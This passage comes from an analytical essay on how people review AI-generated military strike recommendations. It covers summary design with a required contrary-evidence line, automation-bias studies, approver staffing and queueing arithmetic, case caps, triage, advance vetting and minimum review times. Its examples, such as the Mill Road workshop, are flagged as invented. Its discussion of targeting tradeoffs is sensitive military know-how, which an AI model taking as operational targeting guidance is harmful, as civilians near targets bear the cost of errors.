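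Another argument is that analysts will be more careful if someone may read their evidence. This could hold even when the approver has little time, because the reader can be an inspector who comes weeks later. Suppose an analyst submits 50 files a month and an inspector reads a random one in 20. If every file was carelessly prepared, the inspector has a 92 percent chance of reading at least one of them that month. If only one was, the chance of reading it is 5 percent. Disclosure should therefore discourage sloppy habits better than single lapses, provided that inspectors read the files and that something happens when they find a bad one. The argument is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it. It also doesn't apply to software, which doesn't become more careful because someone may inspect its output, although its developers might.

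Finally, an inquiry needs the evidence after something has gone wrong, regardless of how much time the approver had to read it. The inquiry depends on having the file exactly as it stood when the approver decided, along with a record of what the approver opened. If the software keeps adding to the file after the strike, investigators may blame the approver for ignoring a report that wasn't there yet.

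Disclosure also has drawbacks. A commander can defend a bad strike by pointing out that the approver had access to all the evidence, even if reading it would have taken half an hour. People may also be reassured by evidence they haven't read. Warren and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which listing sources made people less likely to accept wrong AI answers, although they clicked on the sources only 22 to 28 percent of the time. Warren and colleagues suspect that the sources' names accounted for much of the effect. The sources in that experiment were good, but an approver who sees "14 reports attached" may be just as impressed when all 14 repeat the same informant's mistake.

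None of the three arguments requires showing the approver everything at once. The first screen can stay short, with the full file one click away, as the documents were for the fact-checkers. But an organisation should count the file as part of the review only if it can confirm from its logs that approvers open the file, and it allows them enough time to read what they open.

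## Writing a summary that an approver can check

An approver with four minutes can't read a 2,700-word evidence file, so the decision will rest mostly on the summary. The analyst or program that writes it chooses which facts to put first and which to leave out, and the approver may never learn the omitted ones. A good summary gives the facts that could change the decision and makes each one easy to check against the file.

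### What comes first

The first line should state what force the approver is being asked to authorize, against whom or what, and when. Otherwise the approver reads the facts without knowing what to look for. The rest is easier to find if it appears under the same headings in the same order every time.

Armed forces already use a format like this on the radio. When troops need an air strike close to their own position, a controller reads the pilot a nine-line brief:

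1. the point where the aircraft starts its attack run
2. the heading from there to the target
3. the distance
4. the target's elevation
5. a description of the target
6. the target's location
7. the mark that will identify it, such as smoke or a laser
8. the position of friendly troops
9. the direction in which the aircraft should leave

Because the controller and the pilot both know the order, the controller can read out the values without naming the lines, and the pilot notices if one is missing. The pilot reads back the elevation, the location and any restrictions, so the controller catches any misheard digit before the pilot drops the bomb.

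The nine-line brief is fast partly because someone has already decided what to attack. Its lines don't cover how the target was identified, how old the information is or whether civilians are nearby, though the controller can add remarks. When the pilot reads back the coordinates, the controller can confirm that the pilot heard them correctly, but not that they are for the right building. An approver's summary should also follow a fixed order, but it needs different lines.

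Short fields also take less time to read than prose. In *Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025), 44 people watched 30-second videos of everyday activities and imagined they were wearing the camera. A simulated smartwatch then recommended an action, such as opening a music playlist, which they could accept or dismiss. Compared with no explanation, a prose explanation added about 4.6 seconds to the decision, and an explanation in four fields (goal, activity, object and location) added about 1.9 seconds. People found the fields less effort to read and felt they understood the AI about as well as with prose.

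Participants' acceptance rate was also about 7 percentage points higher with the fields than with prose or no explanation. Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether accepting the recommendations was right, and the AI had low confidence in half of them. A set of fields may therefore make a weak case easier to accept, unless one of the fields holds the evidence against it.

### The evidence against

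The US Navy built a display with a place for such evidence after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter. A congressional investigation suggested that stress may have contributed, and the Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS).

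*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes mistakes that experienced officers made with their existing equipment in simulated missions. The officers confused the numbers that identify aircraft on the screen, mixed up climbing and descending planes, and sometimes held on to their first view of a threat regardless of what they learned later.

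One panel of the new display, called "basis for assessment," was for cases with conflicting or missing data. When an officer selected an aircraft, the panel showed the system's assessment of whether it was a threat. Below that, it listed the evidence for and against this assessment, what was unknown, and what the officer would have to assume to accept it. For example, to treat an aircraft as a threat, the officer might have to assume that it was carrying a weapon. Seeing this assumption in writing could prompt the officer to send a friendly plane to look.

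The designers of the decision support system chose to give reasons instead of only a command. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison argue in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that an officer who sees only "engage" has to work backwards to the reasons before acting. Officers who tried early versions also wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire, so the system let them call it up for any aircraft.

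Eight expert teams then ran four simulated peacekeeping missions each, two with their usual equipment alone and two with the display added. With the display, they identified more of the critical aircraft and ships early and midway through a mission. They were also more likely to take defensive action in time against an imminent threat.

These results don't show that listing contrary evidence prevents wrong shoot-downs. Morrison and colleagues lacked the resources to test the panels separately, and they don't report how often teams fired on friendly or neutral aircraft. The officers thought the evidence panel would help avoid such mistakes, and rated it a substantial help when the data conflicted and they had time. But when observers checked every minute what the officers were looking at, it was mostly the quicker panels, such as the one with an aircraft's speed and altitude. Two years later,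 in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998) wrote that significant work remained on how to design such systems and train their users.

The officers also found text-heavy panels harder to use. The summary should therefore give contrary evidence in a short line on the first screen, where a hurried approver will see it. If a value is changing, the line should also give the direction. The Navy's display used an arrow to show whether a plane was climbing or descending.

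### Whether to show the machine's verdict

A request for approval already reveals roughly what the machine concluded, but the summary's designer can decide how prominently to show that conclusion and whether to add the machine's reasoning.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on people checking sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot. An AI fact-checker had searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. The researchers compared nine ways of displaying this material against no help, using about 72 people for each. They scored everyone on the 280 sentences the AI was least certain about, where its verdict was right only about 60 percent of the time.

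The table shows how often people judged a sentence correctly. The 45 percent figure is calculated from the others in its row and the AI's accuracy.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

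When people could see the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they did very well if the AI was right and much worse than with no help if it was wrong. Quotations without a verdict helped less when the AI was right but did no harm when it was wrong. For an approver, the cases where the AI is wrong matter most. Offering a bonus for accuracy did not stop people from following wrong verdicts.

The researchers also tried showing two complete arguments, one for each verdict. People scored 64.9 percent, the lowest result, though the difference from having no help could be due to chance. This may be a poor test of the idea, because the AI had not been trained to argue both sides and people had to read twice as much text as in any other display. The result is still a reason to keep the contrary evidence to a line or two instead of adding a second full argument.

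All the displays made people slower. In a later round with the quotations, people checked about one sentence every four minutes. They could do their own research online and had instructions to put quality before quantity. An approver with four minutes for a whole case could check perhaps one claim this thoroughly.

When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with people who had become better at the task with practice, the quotations no longer made a clear difference. People without help got 74.1 percent of the hard sentences right, while those who saw everything, including the AI's confidence, got 70.0 percent. An organisation should therefore test its summaries on experienced approvers as well as new ones.

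A study of clinicians under time pressure seems to support including a recommendation in the summary. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) played recordings about 12 injured children, based on real cases, to 35 emergency doctors, surgeons and other clinicians. Each recording lasted about 90 seconds, and participants had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. In some cases, a screen summarised the findings as they came in. In others, it also gave recommendations at the end, three-quarters of which were correct.

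The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the recommendations as with no screen. They were 1.26 times as high with the summary alone, though that increase could be due to chance. Neither screen slowed people down.

But the difference between the two screens could be due to chance, and in 134 of 408 decisions the participant had moved on before the recommendation appeared. Only 15 decisions changed from wrong to right after a correct recommendation appeared.

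The timing of the answers also casts doubt on the benefit of the recommendations. The two screens worked the same way while the recording was playing, yet among answers that participants settled on during that time, 64 percent were right in the cases with recommendations and 55 percent in those with only a summary. This comparison excludes people who corrected an answer later, but they were too few to explain the whole gap. Some of the apparent benefit probably comes from chance or an easier mix of cases.

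Neither study supports putting the machine's verdict at the top. The summary can state the proposed action, which the approver needs to know, and then the facts. The machine's reasoning can stay in the file until the approver has formed a view.

### How to show doubt

People may follow an AI's wrong verdict even when a percentage shows that its confidence is low. In the fact-checking study, the percentage was fairly reliable, in that the AI was right more often when its confidence was higher. On the sentences it got wrong, its confidence was never above 62 percent, which the display would have labelled "low". But people who saw the verdict with a confidence level still followed it, and did worse on these sentences than people with no help. Showing the verdict without a confidence level did less harm, and possibly none.

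Risk levels given in words can be just as hard to use. One doctor told Mastrianni and colleagues that "medium risk" would leave the doctor wondering, "is it recommended, or is it not?"

Stating what nobody knows is more useful than giving a confidence level such as "70 percent", because an approver who reads "Nobody has checked whether the family is home" knows what to ask for next. The writer should also say how long anyone watched and how clearly they could see, since "No children seen" means a lot after six hours of clear video but very little after two minutes of cloud.

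The line of contrary evidence should stay on the screen in every case. Software could save reading time by showing its reasons only when it is unsure, but then nobody approving force would look for the evidence against a confident mistake. A less serious objection is the extra effort, which 30 of 44 participants disliked when Wang and colleagues' smartwatch hid the explanation behind a button whenever the AI was confident.

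### Linking each claim to its source

The AI fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, and its explanation of each claim had to cite at least one numbered quotation. A program checked that the quotations came word for word from the search results. The AI had been trained on this format, but on average only 33 of its 50 attempts at each sentence passed the program's checks.

In a summary for approvers, each claim can carry a page number that, when clicked, opens the file at that passage, with enough text around it to show the context. A program can reject any quotation that doesn't match the file.

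The link should lead to the original evidence, not to another summary. In the Airwars story, "launching soon" was an exact quotation from a machine translation, so it would have passed a word-for-word check. The approver needed a link to the original message, with a note that no speaker of the dialect had read it. The summary should also show when several claims come from the same informant.

### Judging before the machine's answer appears

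Another way to limit the influence of the machine's conclusion is to ask the approver for a provisional judgment first. The approver reads the facts and records a yes, a no or a request for more information. The system shows the machine's conclusion only after that, and the approver can change their mind.

In the experiments with alien patients, people under time pressure accepted less bad advice if they had answered before seeing it. But Mastrianni and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately overall, when they saw the advice first. If answering first adds 30 seconds per case, an approver with 60 cases in a shift spends an extra half hour. Answering first can also make people reject good advice more often, and users tend to find systems that require it less useful.

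The method needs changing for the approval of force, because an approver who is asked "would you strike?" already knows that the machine has proposed a strike. It makes more sense to ask about the facts, such as what a building is and who is inside, which the approver can answer from the images before reading the analysts' interpretation. If the approver's answer differs from the analysts', the approver should find out why before deciding.

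A 30-second delay matters little for a planned target, but the organisation may have to skip the step when a convoy is about to disappear. Many of the trauma doctors in effect took this step without being asked, since they had answered before the recommendation came. One wrote that a conflicting recommendation was useful even when it was wrong, "because it forces me to stop and think".

### From 2,700 words to 120

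In this invented example, software classifies a workshop as a place where a militia is building rockets and recommends striking it. The evidence file has nine pages, with 600 words on five weeks of satellite images, 700 on phone records, 400 from an informant, 300 of intercepted conversation, 450 from a drone's log and 250 on the neighbours. Reading it takes about eleven minutes. The summary below has about 120 words, counting the headings and page references, and takes half a minute to read.

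| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Strike the Mill Road workshop today as a suspected rocket factory? |
| Identity | An informant saw long metal tubes inside (p. 5). A rocket engineer's phone was there twice (p. 3). No one has seen a rocket. |
| Age of information | Informant's report, six days. Phone records, four days. Drone video, this morning. |
| Strongest contrary fact | This morning's video shows men loading irrigation pipes and pumps from the workshop onto a farm truck (p. 8). |
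| People at risk | The register lists a family of five in the flat upstairs (p. 9). Nobody has checked whether they are home. |
| If the decision waits | No sign of an imminent launch. A drone can watch until midnight. The informant can look inside tonight (p. 8). |

The writer chose what to put in the summary by asking whether each passage could change the decision. The satellite images show trucks coming and going, which fits a rocket factory and a repair shop equally well, so the writer left them in the file and out of the summary. The writer did the same with the intercepted conversation, which mentions a delivery but not what was in it. The summary includes the informant's report and the phone records because the recommendation depends on them.

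An analyst's note in the file refers to "rocket tubes". The writer went back to the informant's report, found "long metal tubes", and used those words in the summary. The mention of the irrigation pipes was in the middle of the drone's log, which an approver reading from page 1 would reach after about nine minutes.

The fields cover five of the six questions that a review must answer. The sixth, whether the law allows the strike, has no field because the answer depends on what the building is and who is in it. A note that a lawyer had cleared the strike would help only if the lawyer had known about the pipes.

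### The same summary without one line

If the writer leaves out the line about the pipes, the rest of the summary is still true, but the tubes and the engineer's phone then both point to a rocket factory, and the family upstairs becomes the main reason to hesitate. A reasonable approver might have someone check the flat and approve the strike once the family has gone out. If the line is included, the tubes could well be irrigation pipes, and the same approver would wait for the informant to look inside.

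An example with invented probabilities shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that without the line, the approver puts the chance of a rocket factory at 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1, and that a scene like the one in the video is five times as likely at an ordinary workshop as at a rocket factory. Dividing the odds by five gives 0.8 to 1, or a chance of about 44 percent, so the building is now more likely to be an ordinary workshop.

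If the last line were left out, an approver would know about the pipes but not that a drone can watch until midnight, and might think the only choices are to strike now or let the rockets get away.

### Whoever writes the summary steers the approver

The main objection to relying on summaries is that the writer gains so much influence over the decision. An analyst who has spent five weeks on the workshop or has a quota of targets to meet could leave out the pipes, or choose a weaker contrary fact, such as a gap in the phone records. Even an honest writer may not recognise the fact that matters most.

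Giving the approver the whole file doesn't remove this influence, since someone also decided to put the pipes on page 8. Replacing the writer with software doesn't remove it either. The Navy's evidence panel, according to Hutchins and colleagues, sorted its data under a fixed set of possible conclusions, so the screen had no place for an explanation its designers hadn't foreseen. An organisation can't stop summaries from steering approvers, but it can make bad steering harder and more likely to be noticed.

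A compulsory field for contrary evidence is the easiest safeguard to add. If the software blocks a case while the field is empty, nobody can skip it by oversight. "None found" should be acceptable only with a note of what the writer searched. A writer can still fill the field with a trivial fact instead of an important one. But if an inspector later finds that the form mentions a gap in the phone records and omits the pipes on page 8, the writer will have to explain that choice.

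It is safer to have someone who did not build the case read the file for reasons to refuse, and then write that line. This takes at least eleven minutes for a file of this length, and it works only if the second writer doesn't benefit from an approval. If both writers answer to a commander who wants more targets, the second may be no more willing than the first to mention the pipes.

A language model could draft either part in seconds, but an approver can't see what it has left out. The model that picked out the facts in Utah's affidavits erred mostly by missing relevant ones. That is worse here than including irrelevant ones, which an approver can skip. Picking out passages isn't the same as summarising them, though, and newer models may do better. A surgical resident in the trauma study worried that an AI summary could put "emphasis on the wrong piece of information".

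Checking quotations word for word wouldn't catch either problem, since every quotation could be exact. It would be better to have the model list every passage that might count against the recommendation, including doubtful ones, and let a person choose the strongest. This person would have to discard many irrelevant passages, but that is easier than noticing a missing one. They should still search the file from time to time, because the list can have gaps. Having the model check its own list is a weak test, as it may miss the same passage twice.

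Whoever writes the summaries, someone should also read a random sample of files in full. This reader decides each case without seeing the summary. If the reader's decision differs from the approver's, they work out which fact made the difference and whether the summary contained it.

The sample has to be large enough to include some bad summaries. If one summary in 20 leaves out a decisive fact, a sample of 30 cases has a 79 percent chance of including at least one such summary, and a sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance. Reading 60 files of 2,700 words takes about eleven hours. For planned targets, the full reading should happen early enough to call off the strike.

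## Setting the time per case and the number of approvers

An approver can check a summary against its file only if someone has allowed time for it. The minutes that an organisation plans for each case are its time budget, which is the sum of four tasks:

minutes per case = reading + looking at images + checking sources + deciding

The Mill Road workshop, with its 120-word summary and 2,700-word file, might get the following budget. The minutes are invented but realistic.

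| Task | What the approver does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reads the summary and 960 words of the file, at 240 words a minute | 4.5 |
| Looking at images | Watches the part of this morning's video that shows the pipes | 3 |
| Checking sources | Opens the informant's original report and checks the date of the register entry | 3 |
| Deciding | Weighs the answers and writes down a reason | 1.5 |
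| Total | | 12 |

This approver reads just over a third of the file. Reading all of it would raise the budget to about 19 minutes.

An organisation can replace these guesses with measurements by timing a few experienced approvers as they work through past cases without a deadline. The cases should include some that deserve refusal, because those take longer. If a sound case takes 12 minutes, a doubtful one takes 30, and one in ten is doubtful, the average is 13.8 minutes. A team that had planned for 12 would be 30 hours short over 1,000 cases.

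### From minutes to people

The number of approvers follows from the time budget:

approvers needed = cases per day × minutes per case ÷ productive minutes per approver

Productive minutes are the minutes an approver can spend on cases. An eight-hour shift might contain five productive hours, with the rest going to briefings, handovers, breaks and other duties.

At 12 minutes each, 1,000 cases take 200 hours, which is a day's work for 40 people. If 1,000 cases arrive every day of the week and each person works five days, the organisation has to employ 56 people. At 20 seconds each, the same 1,000 cases take under six hours, or little more than one person's day. A commander who is short of staff can therefore clear the queue by letting reviews get shorter instead of hiring more people.

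If the number of approvers is fixed, the same calculation gives the time available per case. Twenty people have 100 productive hours a day between them, which is six minutes per case for 1,000 cases and 72 seconds for 5,000, the daily number of targets reported for Maven. In 72 seconds, an approver could read the Mill Road summary and have about 40 seconds left to find out what the men were loading onto the truck.

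### Why a fully busy team is slow

Forty people have exactly enough hours for 1,000 cases, but only if the cases arrive at an even pace. In practice, half an hour may pass with no cases, and then six may arrive at once. The approvers can't use the quiet half hour to review cases that haven't arrived yet, so the six cases have to wait.

The simplest model of a queue shows how quickly the delay grows. It has one approver, who takes cases in the order they arrive. The cases arrive at random, and the time each one needs varies widely around an average. Utilisation is the share of productive time that the approver spends on cases. The average time from a case's arrival to the decision is:

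average time in the system = review time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

The table gives this time for a 12-minute review. The right-hand column uses the standard version of the formula for several people who share one queue.

| Utilisation | One approver | Ten approvers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 60 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 90% | 120 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 95% | 240 minutes | 32 minutes |

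When a lone approver is busy 95 percent of the time, each case takes 12 minutes to review but waits 228 minutes first. Cases wait much less when ten approvers share a queue, because one of them is usually about to finish. But they can share a queue only if each of them can judge every case, which may not be true if some know the area and others don't.

Real delays are likely to be longer than these, because a battle produces cases in bursts. An organisation needs 50 people instead of 40 for its 1,000 daily cases to keep utilisation at 80 percent. Some of these people will sometimes have nothing to do, and a budget office may see that as waste. Fire brigades also accept idle time so that they have enough staff when many calls arrive at once.

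Planned targets are an exception. If a strike is set for next week, its file can wait until tomorrow, so approvers can review such files in quiet hours.

The delay may never show up in an organisation's records, because approvers can remove it by spending less time on each case. Suppose the lone approver at 95 percent utilisation starts spending six minutes on each case instead of 12. Utilisation falls to 47.5 percent, and the average time in the system drops from four hours to 11 minutes. The commander sees much faster decisions and may not know that the approver has stopped opening the sources. Anyone who monitors the queue should therefore monitor review times as well.

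### The case for speed

Armies have good reasons to want quick decisions. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described fighting as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Lyngaas (2026) writes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the side that gets through the loop faster has the advantage. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) quotes Admiral Cooper, whose command ran the American side of the Iran war, as saying that AI tools help leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

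The argument is strongest for defence against incoming weapons. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 about a planned interceptor in space. He hoped it could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile separates into decoys and several munitions. A case file would be useless to an approver with so little time.

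A missed target on the ground can also lead to deaths. Suppose that one in ten recommendations to strike a rocket launcher is wrong, and that a wrong strike kills five civilians. Suppose also that a real launcher has a 30 percent chance of firing during a 12-minute review and killing four people. Striking at once leads to an average of 0.5 deaths per case. Reviewing first leads to 1.08, even if the review catches every mistake. If the chance of firing during the review is only 5 percent, reviewing leads to 0.18 deaths and is the better choice. These numbers are invented, and the law requires more than a comparison of deaths. But they show that the value of speed depends on how likely the target is to do harm in the next few minutes, which the approver has to judge in each case.

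Speed can matter even for planned targets. An army that strikes 1,000 of them on the first day of a war may destroy launchers before their crews can hide them. The army needs 1,000 well-reviewed target files by that day, and it can prepare them in the months before.

### Hiring more approvers

An organisation with more approvers can handle more cases without cutting the time for each. For Utah, de Figueiredo and colleagues suggest paying for more judges, or for specialists who only review warrants.

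Hiring more approvers doesn't guarantee longer reviews, however. Utah's rural judges had far fewer warrants to review than those around Salt Lake City and approved them just as quickly. An organisation that doubles its staff should check whether the time per case actually rises.

Qualified people are also hard to find, as the Pentagon learned when it built up a staff to reduce civilian harm. These specialists tried to work out how people lived in a combat zone so that commanders could take this into account. Some also served as a "red team" that looked for reasons not to strike. In May 2026, the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) reported on the 2022 plan behind this work. Officials from 14 parts of the department said they had struggled to hire and train qualified people, partly because civilian hiring was slow.

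The department had still made progress by February 2025, when senior officials proposed eliminating or sharply reducing parts of the programme. As of April 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth had not announced a decision, but much of the work had already stopped. Parts of the department had lost or reassigned many of the specialists, and the Army had stopped paying for red-team instructors and for a shared database of civilian harm. The department had completed none of the plan's 11 objectives by the September 2025 deadline.

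The Inspector General gives no total for the lost staff. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a report by ProPublica, says the number of civilian-protection staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time. At Central Command it fell from 16 to one, although the command had said it needed at least nine. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) gives the command's earlier number as ten, but also says one person is left.

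These specialists did not approve strikes, so counting approvers would not show the loss. But someone still has to find out who lives near a target. If approvers did this and took five minutes per case, 1,000 cases a day would take another 83 hours, or about 17 more people. If nobody does it, approvers have to decide without knowing who else the strike might harm.

Hegseth thought the programme was out of step with "maximum lethality", according to Defense One, and the Army's leadership called it redundant. Other senior officers disagreed. Hegseth asked 11 commanders to choose between a 65 percent cut, a small office in Washington and abolition. Nine chose the cut, which preserved the most staff, and two refused all three options. Military officials told the Inspector General that the losses increase the risk of hitting the wrong target, which wastes munitions and takes staff away from their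 usual work. The Inspector General did not measure whether such mistakes have become more common.

Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, told the Inspector General that the department already complied with the law and did not need a plan to ensure compliance. But in April 2026 he proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff, according to Defense One.

### Capping the number of cases

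An organisation that can't hire more approvers can limit how many recommendations reach them. At 12 minutes per case and 80 percent utilisation, 20 approvers can review 400 recommendations a day. If the software produces 1,000, the other 600 wait or lapse without a strike.

The cap keeps the review time for each case from shrinking when the software gets faster. It also makes a shortage of approvers visible, because a commander who wants more strikes has to ask for more approvers or openly raise the cap. Without a cap, the commander gets more strikes and shorter reviews, and nobody has to decide whether the extra strikes justify the shorter reviews.

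The drawback is that some of the 600 will be real targets, perhaps including the most dangerous one of the day. Someone also has to choose the 400, and picking those with the highest confidence scores is a poor method, because a high score doesn't mean a target is important. An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, cites the researcher Peter Layton's warning that AI favours easier targets over harder ones.

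A cap can also turn into a quota if superiors start asking why the team reviewed only 350 cases. The cap should limit how many cases approvers receive, without setting a number they must finish or approve.

### Sorting cases by stakes and urgency

Not every case needs 12 minutes. The same 200 hours can be divided unequally, as in this invented example.

| Kind of case | Cases | Minutes each | Hours |
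|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to dismiss, or nobody nearby, such as an abandoned vehicle in open desert | 600 | 4 | 40 |
| Ordinary | 350 | 16 | 93 |
| Gravest, such as a building where families may live | 50 | 80 | 67 |

The most serious cases now get nearly seven times the average review time, with no extra staff. The Cove's essay proposes a similar system for Australian doctrine, with a published table that sets the procedure according to the stage of targeting, the time pressure and how much of the work the AI does.

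The stakes of a case should determine how many minutes it gets, and its urgency should determine its place in the queue. If urgent cases also got fewer minutes, an analyst could make any case easier to approve by calling it urgent.

Sorting has a serious weakness because nobody knows the stakes of a case for certain until someone has reviewed it. A school that the database lists as a military store would go into the four-minute group. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an American online defence magazine, warns of a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. To limit the damage, any approver should be able to move a case into a graver group, and someone should fully review a random sample of the four-minute cases.

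### Vetting targets in advance

Approvers can review planned targets weeks before anyone needs them. If 800 of the 1,000 targets have already passed a full review and need only a three-minute check for changes on the day, those checks take 40 hours. The 200 new cases, at 12 minutes each, take another 40 hours. The total is 80 hours instead of 200, so 16 approvers could do the work instead of 40.

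The danger is that the file goes out of date. The school in Minab had once been part of the base next to it, according to a New York Times report cited by Common Dreams. Defense One writes that early reports on the Pentagon's investigation, which is not yet public, attribute the strike to outdated intelligence. Three senators have cited public reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated map data for the strike, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released doesn't independently establish this.

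If the file did describe the school as part of the base, the approver needed a recent image or a check of how people now used the building. Each advance approval should therefore have an expiry date, after which the target goes back for a full review. Before that date, the approver should use the three-minute check to find out what has changed since the last review and who is there now, rather than to confirm the old conclusion.

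Advance vetting can't cover targets that nobody knew about, such as a truck that appears this morning, but vetting known targets in advance leaves approvers more time for the new ones.

### A second approver for the gravest cases

The Cove's essay also proposes a "second pair of eyes" for AI-recommended strikes above a set threshold, which could be based on expected civilian harm or on whether an ally supplied the recommendation. Each unit would decide in advance who the second person is and how much delay they may add. De Figueiredo and colleagues make similar suggestions for warrants, such as a panel of magistrates for no-knock raids or a compulsory review by a prosecutor.

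The benefit of a second approver depends on whether the two people judge separately. If each catches 60 percent of wrong recommendations and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84 percent. If the second approver trusts the first and signs whatever the first approved, they still catch only 60 percent. Each may also take less care because the other is there. The second approver should therefore decide before seeing the first one's answer, and if they disagree, the case should not proceed until they resolve it. Even then, both may make the same mistake if they read the same misleading summary.

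A second 80-minute review of each of the 50 most serious cases would take 67 more hours a day, or about 13 more people. Having two approvers spend 40 minutes each on a case would take no more reviewer time than one 80-minute review. This is probably better when the evidence is easy to misjudge, and worse when the decisive fact is deep in a long file.

Short deadlines leave little time for advice from a second person. In a scenario from the same essay, a commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike on a target that an ally's analysts have studied for 16 hours. The legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The essay suggests a script of five questions for the legal officer, covering the law, the expected harm, the source of the data, the Australian rules, and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. The questions total about 75 words, so reading them aloud at 150 words a minute takes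 the full 30 seconds and leaves no time for answers. A unit that wants answers would have to ask most of the questions earlier, while the analysts are still building the case.

### When time runs out

Some cases will reach their deadline before anyone has decided, so the system needs a rule for them. For planned targets, the safest rule is to withhold the strike and return the case to the queue, which delays it by a few hours. If strikes instead went ahead unless someone objected, more of them would go ahead without a decision as the team fell further behind.

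Refusal by default loses many targets if the team is too small. Suppose each target stays within reach for one hour. In the simple queue with one approver and 12-minute reviews, 37 percent of cases would take longer than an hour at 80 percent utilisation, and 78 percent at 95 percent. The real shares would be somewhat lower, since expired cases leave the queue and shorten the wait for the rest. A commander who keeps losing targets this way will press for a different rule, so the default is likely to last only if there are enough approvers to make expiry rare.

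Approvers might also let awkward cases expire to avoid explaining a refusal. The log should therefore record expired cases separately from refusals and show whether anyone opened them before they expired.

The rule doesn't suit defence against incoming weapons, where doing nothing may kill the people the system protects. A launcher that is about to fire is less urgent than an incoming weapon but more urgent than a planned target. An organisation could keep one approver free for such cases, so that someone sees them within seconds instead of after a queue of planned targets.

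### Minimum review times

A law or policy could also set a minimum time for each approval. ARI's proposed five-second minimum would require very little time, less than an hour and a half for 1,000 cases.

ARI also considers how long a delay could safely last. It cites research in which position data that arrived about ten seconds late made combat identification significantly less effective. That matters for moving vehicles and people, but it does not rule out a much longer minimum review time for a building. ARI says that commanders could require more time where there are many civilians, the target is ambiguous or the harm would be hard to reverse.

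ARI acknowledges that even a five-second wait would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that didn't wait, and that it might not have saved the British jet that the Patriot battery shot down. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name would have met the five-second minimum.

A longer minimum review time doesn't ensure that approvers spend it reading, an objection de Figueiredo and colleagues raise against timers for judges. An approver whose "approve" button stays locked for 12 minutes could open three cases at once and spend four minutes on each, and the log would show 12 minutes for each case. Approvers may also come to treat the minimum as the normal time.

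Setting a minimum review time doesn't create more staff. If 20 people faced 5,000 cases and had to spend 12 minutes on each, they would finish 500 by the end of the day and leave 4,500 undecided. The organisation has to provide enough staff hours before it can require the minimum. It could then use the minimum to flag fast approvals rather than block them. An approval that came much too quickly would go to a colleague before the strike, while an approver who had already discussed the case by radio would only have to explain that.

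### Redesigning the review

The War on the Rocks essay argues that Western armies can't get the full advantage of AI targeting while keeping their present reviews. It recommends redesigning the reviews instead of abandoning them, because restraint holds alliances together and keeps voters' support. The essay calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds per decision, but this is true only if one person makes all the decisions. But the essay is right that reviews designed for dozens of targets a day will fail at 1,000 unless something changes.

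One of the essay's proposals is that allied governments agree now on which judgments a person must make. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser assesses whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser assesses whether it would be wise. The essay describes an enemy commander who is responsible for scores of deaths and is about to leave his compound. A strike would be lawful, but the compound is near a treasured cultural site, and he is in secret talks that could lead to a ceasefire. Nobody could weigh all this in the 1.5 minutes that the Mill Road budget allows for deciding. If governments want a person to weigh it, someone has to consider the talks before the commander prepares to leave.

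The essay also proposes using AI to help with the review, for instance by finding similar past cases or arguing against each recommendation. This could reveal a contrary fact that a hurried analyst had missed. The essay acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can take as much time as the machine saves.

The Pentagon has already tried AI for part of this work. In an Army exercise, an AI assistant cut the time needed to produce assessments of the civilian surroundings by 97 percent, according to an unreleased Pentagon report obtained by The Intercept. The figure doesn't show whether the assessments were right, and approvers would still have to read them. At two minutes per assessment and 1,000 cases a day, the reading would add 33 hours of work a day, which would take about seven more people.

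## Testing whether approvers still judge each case

An organisation that pays for 12 minutes of review per case needs to know whether its approvers spend that time judging the case. It probably already has figures for review time and for the refusal rate, which is the share of recommendations that approvers reject or send back. Neither figure alone is enough to show that a review is substantive. A long review time may include interruptions, and the reading-speed test can detect only reviews that are too short.

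A 1 percent refusal rate could come from careless approvers who stop only absurd cases, or from careful approvers whose analysts rarely send them a bad case. When de Figueiredo and colleagues showed people their Utah results, some saw proof of a broken system and others saw a system working as it should. Both groups included judges, police officers and lawyers. The researchers couldn't tell which group was right because nobody knows how many of the applications deserved refusal.

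### Comparing refusals with errors

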